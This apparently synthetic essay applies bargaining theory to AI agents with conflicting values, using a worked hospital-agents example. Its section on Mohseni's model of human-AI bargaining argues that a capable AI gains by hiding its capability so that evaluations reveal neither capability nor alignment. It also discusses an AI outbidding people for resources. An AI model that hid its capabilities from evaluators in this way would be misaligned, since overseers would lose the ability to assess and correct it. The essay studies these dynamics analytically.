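# Bargaining among agents with conflicting values to set shared behavioural constraints

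## How bargaining theory describes agents that want different things

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about parties who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. Economists developed it for wage talks, trade between states and sales between one seller and one buyer. The same mathematics applies to AI agents with different owners, and to bargaining over a rule about how each agent may act rather than over a price.

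An agent's value system consists of what it values, how much weight it gives each value, and how it uses those values to judge options. A shared constraint is a rule of conduct that all parties to an agreement accept, whatever else each wants. Agents whose value systems conflict can still have good reason to want shared constraints. The hard part is choosing among the many constraints that would leave everyone better off than having none.

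### Why separate agents need common rules

When one organisation runs every agent in a system, a clash between two of them is a design fault, and the organisation can rewrite either one. It cannot rewrite agents that other organisations run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, uses the term "federated governance" for the case in which several organisations place agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. No organisation can then change the whole system alone. On the open internet, agents may meet without any agreed rules.

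*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) contrasts groups of agents that share a goal with groups that don't. In a coding system, a planner, an executor and a reviewer have different jobs but the same goal. In a market, each agent seeks its own profit and may comply with the platform's aims, ignore them or undermine them. Market agents need common rules about which actions they may take, what information they see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation.

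Better engineering of each agent would not remove the conflict. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that when companies develop agents under incompatible value frameworks, the agents' aims can collide even though neither agent malfunctions by its own criteria. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) gives the example of a building in use, where several parties have partly conflicting interests and an artificial agent increasingly represents each of them. Agents join and leave, and nobody can assume that they share a goal. Some of this has yet to happen. Lee and colleagues hold that no existing system has all the features of a true society of agents, and Reid and colleagues describe dealings across organisations as only beginning.

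Bargaining over a rule of conduct differs from the textbook case, in which two people divide a dollar. Both want the same thing, and every cent that one gains the other loses. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the modern theory, showed that when the parties can pay each other and value money roughly in proportion to its amount, each ends up with the same money profit. A rule, by contrast, binds everyone at once, so nobody can take a larger share of it. One agent might give up some privacy so that another gains some speed, and there may be no currency in which the winner could compensate the loser. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) uses a closer model throughout, in which the European Union and a candidate country must agree on a single tariff rate or the country does not join.

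### Two hospital agents and one number

Suppose two hospital agents plan to run a joint service. Before it can start, they must agree on a number c from 0 to 1, the share of patient records that either agent may pass on without asking. Agent A puts privacy first and has utility 1 − c², while agent B puts fast treatment first and has utility 2c. If they fail to agree, the service does not run and both get 0.

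An agent's utility measures how good an outcome is by that agent's own values. The number comes from the agent's choices between gambles, a method that Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. At c = 0.5, A's utility is 0.75, which means that A is indifferent between c = 0.5 for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of c = 0 and a 25% chance of no agreement. B's utility at c = 0.5 is 1, halfway between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes, so B is indifferent between c = 0.5 for certain and a coin toss between c = 1 and no agreement.

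Gambles like these determine only how an agent values outcomes relative to one another. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. B's preferences are the same whether its designers write them as c or as 200c + 7. Much of the difficulty discussed later arises because the scale is arbitrary.

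The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that a possible agreement would give the parties. Here c = 0 gives A 1 and B 0, c = 0.5 gives them 0.75 and 1, and c = 1 gives them 0 and 2. On a graph, the combinations form a curve that bulges outwards, because A minds the first few records much less than the last few. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 lowers A's utility by only 0.01, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.19. B gains 0.2 each time. The theory also lets agents agree on a lottery, such as a coin toss between c = 0 and c = 1. This coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so a plain agreement on c = 0.5 is better for A and equally good for B.

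The disagreement point is what each party gets if no agreement is reached, here 0 for both. Kıbrıs stresses that it differs from the other points on the graph because a single party can bring it about by refusing, while any agreement needs everyone's consent. No agent will therefore accept less than its disagreement utility.

An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. The coin toss is not Pareto-efficient, but every fixed value of c from 0 to 1 is, because raising c hurts A and lowering it hurts B. Efficiency therefore rules out wasteful agreements, but the agents can still disagree about which value of c to choose.

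### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

A bargaining solution is a general rule that picks one outcome from every feasible set and disagreement point. Instead of proposing a rule and defending it, Nash listed conditions that a sensible rule should meet and then asked which rules meet them all. In plain words, the conditions are these:

1. The outcome is Pareto-efficient.
2. If the problem looks exactly the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
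3. Writing an agent's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
4. If some options disappear but the agreement that the parties would have chosen remains, they still choose it. The usual name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

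(A's utility − A's disagreement utility) × (B's utility − B's disagreement utility)

This is the Nash solution. (A version with unequal bargaining weights drops the second condition.) For the hospital agents both disagreement utilities are 0, so the product is

(1 − c²) × 2c = 2c − 2c³

The product's slope is 2 − 6c². The product is largest where the slope is zero, which gives c² = 1/3 and c ≈ 0.577, so the agents may pass on about 58% of records without asking. A then gets 0.667 and B gets 1.155. The product is 0.770, compared with 0.750 at c = 0.5 and 0.714 at c = 0.7.

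The rule multiplies the two agents' gains, so it balances percentage changes in them. Starting from c = 0.577, a tiny increase in c raises B's gain by the same percentage as it lowers A's. Below that point, the percentage increase for B would be larger than the percentage decrease for A, and above it, the reverse would be true. Percentages do not depend on units, so the rule can weigh A's gain against B's without putting them on one scale.

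Nash's proof makes the role of each condition clearer. Dividing A's utility by 0.667 and B's by 1.155, which the third condition allows, makes the agreement c = 0.577 worth exactly 1 to each agent. In these new units, no value of c gives the two agents a total above 2. The proof then uses a larger, imaginary problem that is symmetric between the agents. Its outcomes fill a square that has one side on the line where the total is 2 and contains all the real outcomes. By efficiency and symmetry, the answer to this problem is 1 for each agent. That point is still available when the imaginary outcomes are removed, so by the fourth condition it is also the answer to the real problem.

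That last step depends mainly on the fourth condition, which is the one people criticise. Nash defended it by arguing that if two rational parties regard an agreement as fair within a large set, they should be willing to promise not to seek anything outside a smaller set that includes it. Suppose a regulator caps c at 0.8. The agents were going to choose 0.577 anyway, so on Nash's view the cap should make no difference.

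### An objection, and a different solution

B might see the cap differently, because B has lost its best outcomes while A has lost only outcomes it disliked. If B was entitled to 0.577 partly because it was willing to give up c = 1, then the cap ought to weaken B's claim.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offered a solution that works this way. Look at the most each party could get from any agreement that the other would still accept, and give each party the same fraction of that maximum gain. A's best is 1 (at c = 0) and B's best is 2 (at c = 1), so the fractions are equal when

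(1 − c²)/1 = 2c/2, which is c² + c − 1 = 0

This gives c = 0.618, so A gets 0.618 and B gets 1.236, each 61.8% of that agent's best possible payoff. Under the regulator's cap, B's best possible payoff falls to 1.6 and c falls to 0.554.

In place of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a monotonicity condition: if the set of possible outcomes expands without changing one party's best outcome, the other party should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this condition, as the hospital example shows. Suppose a new masking tool removes most of the privacy loss from passing on records. A's utility now stays at 1 until c reaches 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at c = 1. A loses less from sharing than before at every c between 0 and 1. Yet the Nash solution now involves less sharing, with c falling from 0.577 to 0.5 and B's utility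 from 1.155 to 1. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, c rises to 0.667 and both agents gain.

That seems a serious drawback of Nash's rule for agents whose tools keep changing. But the rival rule's answer depends on extreme outcomes that nobody expects to adopt, so an agent benefits if its own favourite extreme remains an option. Removing a cap of 0.8 moves the agreement towards B, although neither the old agreement nor the new one is near the values that the cap excluded. Economists have not settled the matter. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) weakens Nash's fourth condition instead of dropping it, and derives a family of solutions that bridges the two rules.

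### Equal gains and the largest total

Two further solutions use ideas that most people would think of before any product or fraction. The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the efficient agreement that gives all parties equal gains. For the hospital agents it requires

1 − c² = 2c, which is c² + 2c − 1 = 0

so c = 0.414, and each agent gets 0.828. This solution meets an even stronger monotonicity condition than Kalai–Smorodinsky: when the possibilities expand, no party ever loses. With the masking tool, both agents go from 0.828 to 1. It also ignores the regulator's cap, as the Nash solution does. On feasible sets with flat edges it can leave unclaimed a gain that one party could have had at no cost to the other, but that is a small defect. Its real price is Nash's third condition, since "equal gains" means something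 only if a unit of A's utility and a unit of B's are the same size.

The other idea is to maximize the plain sum of utilities, 1 − c² + 2c. Its slope, 2 − 2c, is positive until c reaches 1, so the sum is largest at c = 1, where the agents pass on any record without asking. B then gets 2 and A gets nothing. Even over the last tenth of the records, A loses 0.19 and B gains 0.2, so the sum still rises.

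At c = 1, A is no better off than with no deal, so it has no reason to agree. If A had valued the absence of a joint service at 0.1, the sum would still have been largest at c = 1, and A would have refused. As Kıbrıs notes, this solution does not depend on the disagreement point, so it needs a separate requirement that no agent falls below that point. It also fails the monotonicity conditions and, like the egalitarian solution, needs units that can be compared between agents.

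| Solution | c | A's utility | B's utility | c if B's utility is written as c instead of 2c | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1.155 | 0.577 | Monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.618 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | 0.414 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.618 | Independence of units |
| Plain sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Independence of units, and monotonicity |

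The choice between these rules matters in practice for agents that different parties train separately. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a small game in which the agents can coordinate on an outcome worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, or on an outcome worth 2 to each. Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects the first outcome, equalising them selects the second, and maximising the Nash product selects a fair coin toss between the two. A developer could defend any of these choices. Engineers already treat the question as open. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares the same four solutions as possible interpretations of fairness for pairs of agents that can shorten their routes through a network by helping each other.

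### Can anyone compare A's utility with B's?

The fifth column of the table shows what happens if B's designers record its utility as c instead of 2c. B still ranks every outcome and every gamble as before. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not change, because each compares an agent's gain only with other gains of the same agent, so the unit cancels out. The egalitarian solution rises from 0.414 to 0.618, and the solution that maximises the sum of utilities falls from 1 to 0.5.

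The two jumps go in opposite directions. A rule that equalises gains gives B more to make up for its smaller numbers, while a rule that adds gains up gives B less, because each record B receives now adds less to the total. In a similar test on the tariff negotiation, Kıbrıs doubles the European Union's payoffs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at one half, while the egalitarian tariff rises to two thirds, which favours the candidate.

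Bargaining solutions that don't depend on how each person's utility is scaled can't be used to judge whether an agreement was lopsided. In Nash's own example of barter, Bill and Jack swap a handful of objects, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill did not necessarily do better, because the two numbers are on unrelated scales. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) argues that ideas of fairness and efficiency, at least in their traditional form, need utilities that mean the same thing for everyone, while much of bargaining theory starts by assuming that they don't.

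Solutions that ignore the units of utility still depend on each party's attitude to risk, because utilities are derived from choices between gambles. In the tariff example, when Kıbrıs makes the candidate country more cautious about gambles without changing which tariffs it prefers, the Nash tariff falls from one half to one third and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff falls to 0.38. The candidate wanted a high tariff, so its caution leaves it worse off. It is hard to see why caution about gambles should leave a party with a worse rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected to using such utilities in ethics on the related ground that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance.

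Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejected that objection and was more hopeful about comparison in general. He distinguished comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain from a change. Maximising a sum and equalising gains need only the second kind of comparison. Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off person, at least in its utility-based version, needs the first. Harsanyi then argued that people's tastes differ because of factors such as genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect those factors to satisfaction in everyone. In principle, then, one person can meaningfully estimate what another gets out of something, even though the estimate may well be wrong.

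This is a fair answer to the sceptic about human beings and ordinary goods, but it helps much less with the hospital agents. Harsanyi's argument relies on a psychology that people share, and two AI systems from different developers may share nothing equivalent. He allowed that even between people, comparison might fail for enjoyments that one of them cannot share at all, such as an esoteric kind of abstract art. One could instead compare the interests of the people whom the agents serve, but then somebody has to decide how much one patient's privacy is worth in terms of another patient's waiting time, which is close to what A and B were already arguing about.

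For two parties, the Nash solution offers a partial remedy. Rachmilevitch shows that, whatever units one uses, it always gives each party at least the smaller of what it would get from equal gains and from the largest sum. B, for instance, gets 1.155 under Nash, which is more than the 0.828 it would get from equal gains but less than the 2 it would get from the largest sum. Nash's is the only solution with this property among those that ignore units and respond smoothly to small changes in the problem. So if an agent complains about the Nash outcome, at least one of these two respectable principles would have given it no more. With three or more parties, no solution that ignores units can provide this guarantee.

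### Five views of how to set the rule

The axioms do not settle the more basic question of what a solution is for. Nash meant his to describe what rational bargainers should expect to get, while others read a solution as advice to an arbitrator. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, side with Nash and say that the theory they study has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. All the solutions above are also limited because they depend only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Two agents haggling over parking spaces would get the same answer as A and B if they had the same utilities. The patients whose records are at issue count only as far as A or B values them.

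There are five main views of how agents with conflicting values should set shared constraints. The first is that terms should reflect bargaining power, so the party with less to lose from a breakdown gets more of what it wants. The second is that terms should protect the vulnerable, because a weak bargaining position does not justify a worse rule. The third is that agents should merge their values into one specification and all act on it. The fourth is that agents should agree only on rules of conduct and keep their own values. The fifth is that agents should work out the agreement they would have reached by negotiating, and follow it without negotiating.

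## The view that terms should follow power

Agents with different owners often have no court to enforce their agreements, so an agreement lasts only while each party prefers it to leaving. This is the best argument for letting terms follow power. Suppose hospital agent B could run a service without A, worth 1.4 to B. The egalitarian solution, c = 0.414, offers B only 0.828. B will refuse to sign, or will sign and leave later, and A will get 0. If A conceded slightly more than c = 0.7, B would stay and A would keep about 0.51.

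In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik calls compromise "necessarily weighted by power" and illustrates this with two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, even with the animal suffering they contain, while animal welfarists want to remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. The winner imposes its values and scores 100, and the loser scores 0. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, their expected score is 80 and the welfarists' is 20, so neither side will accept a deal worth less to it than that.

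Both sides can still do better with a deal than by racing, because the welfarists can start with the animals that ecologists care least about, such as insects. Tomasik assumes that the ecologists' score is 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists' score is w, which is the hospital curve with both scales running to 100. If the disagreement point is 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists, the Nash solution gives the ecologists 88.9 and the welfarists 33.3. An equal split would give each side 61.8, which is less than the 80 the ecologists expect from racing, so they would rather race.

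Tomasik points out that the argument applies only to agents who value each further unit of control less than the last. If there are M units of matter, an agent that values matter by the square of its amount would prefer an even chance of getting all of it, with an expected value of M²/2, to a certain half, worth M²/4, so it would rather fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Armstrong's *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy* uses a more lopsided pair, a republic that spans the galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If an arbitrator puts their utilities on a common 0-to-1 scale and weights them equally, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes to the slug, which the republic would never accept. Armstrong's alternative sets each party's 0 at what it has without a deal and its 1 at what it would have if it controlled all the other party's decisions, then maximises the sum.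 The republic could gain at most a leaf, so the rule greatly magnifies its interest in that leaf and shrinks the slug's interest in a galaxy. For the evenly matched hospital agents, the rule gives c = 0.5.

The rule works badly when the parties are almost equal. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that if two people value resources in proportion to their amount and one owns slightly more, the rule gives everything to the person who owns more. Armstrong replied that an agent who does not know whom it will meet should expect to win as often as it loses. But an agent usually has some idea of its own strength, and one that is about to lose everything will not agree to the rule. The rule therefore lacks the stability that made power-based terms attractive.

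### Power as a bargaining weight

Most economists put power into the Nash solution in a more moderate way. The weighted, or asymmetric, Nash solution maximises

(A's gain)^(1 − p) × (B's gain)^p

where p, between 0 and 1, is B's bargaining weight. Anbarci and Sun trace it to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connected the weights with numbers of people: a weight of 0.8 for B gives the same answer as an ordinary Nash product in which A's gain appears once and B's gain four times, as though four copies of B were facing one A.

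For the hospital agents, the product is largest where p(1 − c²) = 2(1 − p)c², so

c = √(p/(2 − p))

| B's weight p | c | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.333 | 1.633 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A weight alone explains very little, since anyone can say afterwards that the party with the better terms must have had the larger p. The theory needs a source for the weight that can be observed before the bargaining. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, supplied one by modelling the negotiation itself. One party makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Both parties lose by delay, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out when the time came.

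Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of an eventual agreement by 4% for A and 1% for B. When A proposes, it offers the smallest c that B will accept, which is 99% of the c that B would propose a round later. When B proposes, it leaves A with 96% of the utility that A would get from its own proposal a round later. The only pair of offers that meets both conditions is 0.814 from A and 0.823 from B. Whoever goes first, the other accepts at once, but the terms still depend on how much each would have lost by waiting.

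As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the two offers meet at about 0.82. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches a Nash solution when the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible. If the pressure comes from impatience, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to that party. If A's discount rate is four times B's, A's weight is a quarter of B's, so B's weight is 0.8 and c is 0.816.

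Fear that the talks will collapse can also push parties to settle. If the parties don't mind waiting but each refusal carries a small risk that some outside event ends the negotiation for good, their weights are equal, however strong either may be in other respects. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues combines this risk with impatience by making each party's weight proportional to 1/(risk of breakdown + its own discount rate). If the discount rates are 4% for A and 1% for B, and both agents get 0 after a breakdown, adding a 2% risk of breakdown lowers B's weight from 0.8 to 0.67 and c to 0.71. The risk therefore helps the less patient side, because patience is worth less when the talks may not last.

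The form of the cost matters too. Rubinstein also studied parties who pay a fixed amount for each round instead of losing a percentage. If the party that makes the first offer has the lower cost, it takes the entire surplus, however small the difference. This result is a poor basis for designing rules for real agents, but it shows how far "power" in these models depends on details of the negotiation that have little to do with strength in the ordinary sense.

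### Power as a worse fallback

Strength also enters through the disagreement point. Give the hospital agents equal weights again, but suppose B can flood A's servers with requests if the talks fail, which would lower A's disagreement utility from 0 to −1. B's stays at 0. The Nash product is now

(2 − c²) × 2c

which is largest at c² = 2/3, or c = 0.816. This is exactly where a weight of 0.8 put the agreement. Someone who saw only the final number could not tell whether B had got it by waiting patiently or by threatening A.

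A party's outside option, meaning its option to leave and deal with someone else, works differently from a threat. In the survey by Binmore and colleagues, it has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get by staying. If B's separate service were worth 1 instead of 1.4, B would still settle at c = 0.577, because that already gives it 1.155. At 1.4, B gets exactly 1.4 and A keeps the rest. Economists who model wage talks often treat the outside option as the disagreement point instead. With B's option worth 1, that would wrongly move c to 0.768. The result depends on the order of play. If a party can leave just after the other has refused its offer, as on the telephone, several outcomes become possible.

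The examples so far use an assumed disagreement point. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose it. Each party first makes a binding threat about what it will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain from the point that the two threats create. All equilibria of this game lead to the same agreement, but this result applies only if the parties can bind themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that people often can, and Binmore and colleagues share his doubt.

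Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object that in standard theory a party's power in a fight does not affect how the parties divide what the fight would have wasted. In their example, two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros. A lawsuit would waste seven and leave one sibling with two and the other with one. The ordinary Nash solution splits the seven equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would first agree to take the two and the one that a lawsuit would leave them, and would then face the same kind of dispute over the remaining seven, with the same two-to-one advantage. Repeating this step until nothing is left gives 6.67 and 3.33. If they are right, a strong party's advantage both raises its fallback relative to the other party's and gives it a larger share of everything above the fallbacks.

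A threat can make a party's fallback worse than its no-interaction baseline, which is what it would have had if the parties had never met. In this example, A's baseline is 0 and B's threat puts A's fallback at −1. No agreement can leave A below 0, because c can't go above 1, where A gets 0. If the parties were also bargaining over payments, B might demand one, and A could then rationally sign an agreement that left it worse off than if it had never met B.

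### A model of humans and AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a model around that gap. He challenges the hope that people and AI systems will go on needing each other, so that trade will keep the relationship good for people regardless of what the AI values. He compares the agreement with the world before AI, while earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI mostly compared peace with war.

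Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans can match their pre-AI standard of living with less than the whole. Say they need a quarter, which in Mohseni's formula means that AI has made each unit four times as productive for them. Four other quantities matter:

- Capability is how much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources.
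- Independence is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human labour and institutions. At 1 it doesn't need people at all.
- The cost of conflict is what each side loses if bargaining fails. For humans it is a fraction of their pre-AI payoff.
- Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on the human payoff. The rest of the weight is on its own goal.

The parties reach the weighted Nash solution. The AI's bargaining weight reflects its patience, speed and other advantages that the disagreement point doesn't capture.

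Take first an AI with no alignment. It gives people resources only to keep its own production going, and it will never pay more than their cooperation is worth. If humans need a quarter and the AI could produce 60% of its output alone, cooperation is worth 40% to it, so a deal can leave both sides better off than without each other. Once independence passes 75%, no such deal exists. Capability drops out of this condition, because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation and more from going alone in the same proportion. (Humans also need enough to sustain the work they do for the AI, which here is assumed to be less than a quarter.)

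An AI that depends on humans may still leave them worse off than they would be without it, even if the agreement between them is peaceful and efficient. Suppose the AI depends on humans completely, but they need only 5% of resources to keep working and would lose half their pre-AI payoff in a breakdown. As the AI's bargaining weight approaches 1, their payoff under the agreement approaches half its pre-AI level, and their share of resources approaches about a tenth. They accept because refusing would leave them no better off.

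Humanity's other source of leverage is its ability to do damage. Against a fully independent AI with no alignment, humans can reach their old standard of living only if they can destroy more than a quarter of what the AI can produce. A fixed capacity for damage soon becomes too small as the AI grows more capable. Five units of output is half of what an AI with capability 10 can produce, but a twentieth of what one with capability 100 can. Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests on this leverage alone as mutual benefit, since the AI would do better without people.

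### How much alignment the model requires

When leverage is gone, only the AI's concern for people can keep them at their baseline. Their payoff there is 0.632 on Mohseni's scale. Leaving them a quarter of resources costs the AI a quarter of its capability in goal output, so it gains from doing so only if

alignment × 0.632 > (1 − alignment) × 0.25 × capability

Alignment must be at least 0.80 at capability 10 and at least 0.98 at capability 100. These minimums do not depend on which bargaining solution the parties use, but they rise to 0.87 and 0.99 if the AI also has all the bargaining power.

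The 0.98 figure depends on the units of the two payoffs, so it doesn't mean "98% good". The hospital agents had the same difficulty when B's designers halved its scale. Mohseni claims only that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, provided the AI's goal is insatiable, and this result holds whatever the units. A goal is insatiable if the value the AI puts on another unit of resources rises without limit relative to the value humans put on one.

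Mohseni's results depend heavily on this premise. He solved the model at 16,384 combinations of parameters, once with a goal whose value grows with capability and once with a goal whose value does not. Where the AI was highly independent and strong and conflict was harmful to humans, the median requirement was 0.984 with the first goal and 0.511 with the second. The choice of bargaining solution mattered much less. For AIs with independence above 0.8, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all gave medians between 0.96 and 0.98.

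Competition within each side also affects the terms. If several groups of people can supply the same input, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. A group has leverage only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. Among AIs, a variant that keeps all its resources grows faster than one that leaves people a quarter of them, unless the expected penalty for keeping everything is at least that large.

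### Agreements while power is shifting

The opening argument for power-based terms was that parties keep agreements that match their strength. Mohseni's model shows that such agreements are stable only while the balance of power is stable. Suppose humans can still stop the transition to a more capable and independent AI. They will stop it if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one, even when some later division would benefit both sides. The AI would gain by promising better terms, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise.

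Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one computed example, humans stopped the transition wastefully in 65% of later situations when alignment was 0, in 86% when it was 0.8, and in none when it was 0.998 or more. Moderate alignment improved the present agreement, so humans had more to lose by continuing the transition. A commitment device would help, but its terms must also be bargained over, so Mohseni recommends building it while people still have leverage.

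Parties may also hide their power. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI benefits from appearing weaker, as long as it loses less by hiding than it expects to gain from being allowed to continue. An aligned AI that values continuing has the same incentive as a misaligned one. When highly capable AIs are not too common, in equilibrium they all hide, and evaluations reveal neither capability nor alignment. When agents negotiate over a rule, a party's apparent strength may therefore be a poor guide to the terms that power would produce.

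### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes without proof that as AI grows more capable, it becomes more independent and a stronger bargainer, and that conflict becomes more damaging for humans and less damaging for the AI. New kinds of work for people could instead keep the AI dependent on humans. Most of the results also treat humanity as one party and all AI systems as another, which is very different from a market with many owners and many agents.

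One objection is that some very unequal partnerships last in nature, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it gained another way to do their work. Another objection is that, with enough growth, supporting people will take only a small share of resources. Mohseni answers that an indifferent AI still loses something on every unit it leaves them. He concedes that the alignment requirement need not approach 1 if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability.

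He also concedes that an AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone, and they would then keep their baseline. But he replies that an AI could harm people without being hostile, because it would make them poorer if it outbid them for land and energy. The last objection is that law could protect the weaker party. Mohseni answers that somebody must still enforce the law after people have lost their leverage, and that the enforcer would then need to care about them. This seems right for a world with one dominant AI. It is less convincing for many agents of similar strength, because any of them might lose more by breaking a common rule than it gained.

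### Does power weighting reward threats?

If a worse fallback for A means better terms for B, B has a reason to look for ways to hurt A. Diffractor works through this incentive in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* for games in which the parties can pay each other. Under one well-known solution, the "CoCo value", each side's fallback is the action that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. If one party acquires an action that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to prevent, it can demand $500 for not using it. Both parties therefore have a reason to invest in threats, even though neither carries them out.

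Diffractor's proposed repair is to count only fallbacks that each side would actually choose if the talks failed, given what the other side was doing. Flooding A's servers brings B no benefit, so B would not do it after a real breakdown if it made B even slightly worse off. A's disagreement utility would then return to 0 and c to 0.577. Many fallbacks may fit this description, with no obvious way to choose among them, and Diffractor found no satisfactory version for more than two parties. One commenter objected that an agent free to choose its policy in advance can choose to carry out its threats, and that the repair gives agents a new reason to alter their preferences before they bargain.

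Even a perfect repair would remove only the harm done to gain leverage. The stronger party would still cause harm in pursuit of its own goals, as Mohseni's AI does when it outbids people for land. That harm may be the greater danger for a weak party facing an indifferent one.

Defenders of the theory instead reply that they use it to predict terms, not to endorse them. This describes their work accurately. Tomasik says of the greater influence of the powerful that "we may not like this fact", and Binmore and colleagues set questions of justice aside. But the prediction is less secure than the formulas for two parties suggest. The survey gives an example in which three parties take turns to propose, and any division can be an equilibrium if they are patient enough. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds a game that the parties play in every period without agreement. Fully informed,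 rational parties may then delay agreement, and may settle on inefficient terms. None of these theorems settles the empirical question of how strongly leverage affects present language models.

The defence also suits an observer better than a designer, who helps determine whether threats work by deciding how an agent will respond to them. If A's developer builds it to concede whenever B can hurt it, other agents will learn that they can gain by threatening A. If the developer builds it to refuse, A may sometimes suffer the harm, but B has less reason to acquire the means to inflict it. A's developer therefore cannot treat the power-weighted outcome as fixed. Even where the prediction is right, a party that signs because it has no better choice can still have a complaint about the terms, which is why Rawls denied that threat advantage could be a basis for justice.

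## The view that terms should protect the vulnerable

A party to a negotiation is vulnerable if it would lose a lot when talks fail and has little that the other side needs. A hospital's only supplier of a rare drug may face ruin if talks fail, but it is not vulnerable, because the hospital needs the drug. Hospital agent A becomes vulnerable if B can run a service worth 1 without A. If talks then break down at c = 0.577, A loses everything the joint service would have given it, while B loses only 13%. On the view that terms should protect the vulnerable, this imbalance is no reason to give A a worse rule and may be a reason to give it a better one.

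Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, stated the negative half of the view: "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". The background to the remark is a lecture by Braithwaite (1955), *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, which used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other by playing. The trumpeter got more evenings because he would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while the pianist preferred silence. The pianist therefore got fewer evenings because he would suffer more if they failed to agree.

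Rawls objects that "arbitrary contingencies" bias the outcome when the parties know their own situations. He would have them choose principles without knowing who they are, so that nobody could hold out for terms that suit them. Contractualist proposals for AI, discussed in a later section, build on that idea.

B's owner could reply that it earned its leverage. It may have paid for the staff and software that let B run a service alone, and it would object to A getting better terms because A's owner spent less. This argument has some force for B's separate service but none for B's threat to flood A's servers, which creates nothing of value to anyone. Much of what follows depends on whether a protective rule can distinguish these two kinds of leverage.

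### Those with nothing to contribute

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to draw that line within a theory of self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he derived morality from a bargain among people who know their own strengths and care only about their own aims. His "Lockean proviso" bars them from bringing into the bargain any advantage gained by making others worse off. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, explains that if the strong may first prey on the weak, the weak will agree out of desperation, and the strong will have to spend resources on coercion to hold them to the deal.

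The parties then minimise the largest relative concession, which for two parties gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If B's threat lowers A's disagreement utility to −1, that solution gives c = 0.732. The proviso restores A's disagreement utility to 0, and c falls to 0.618.

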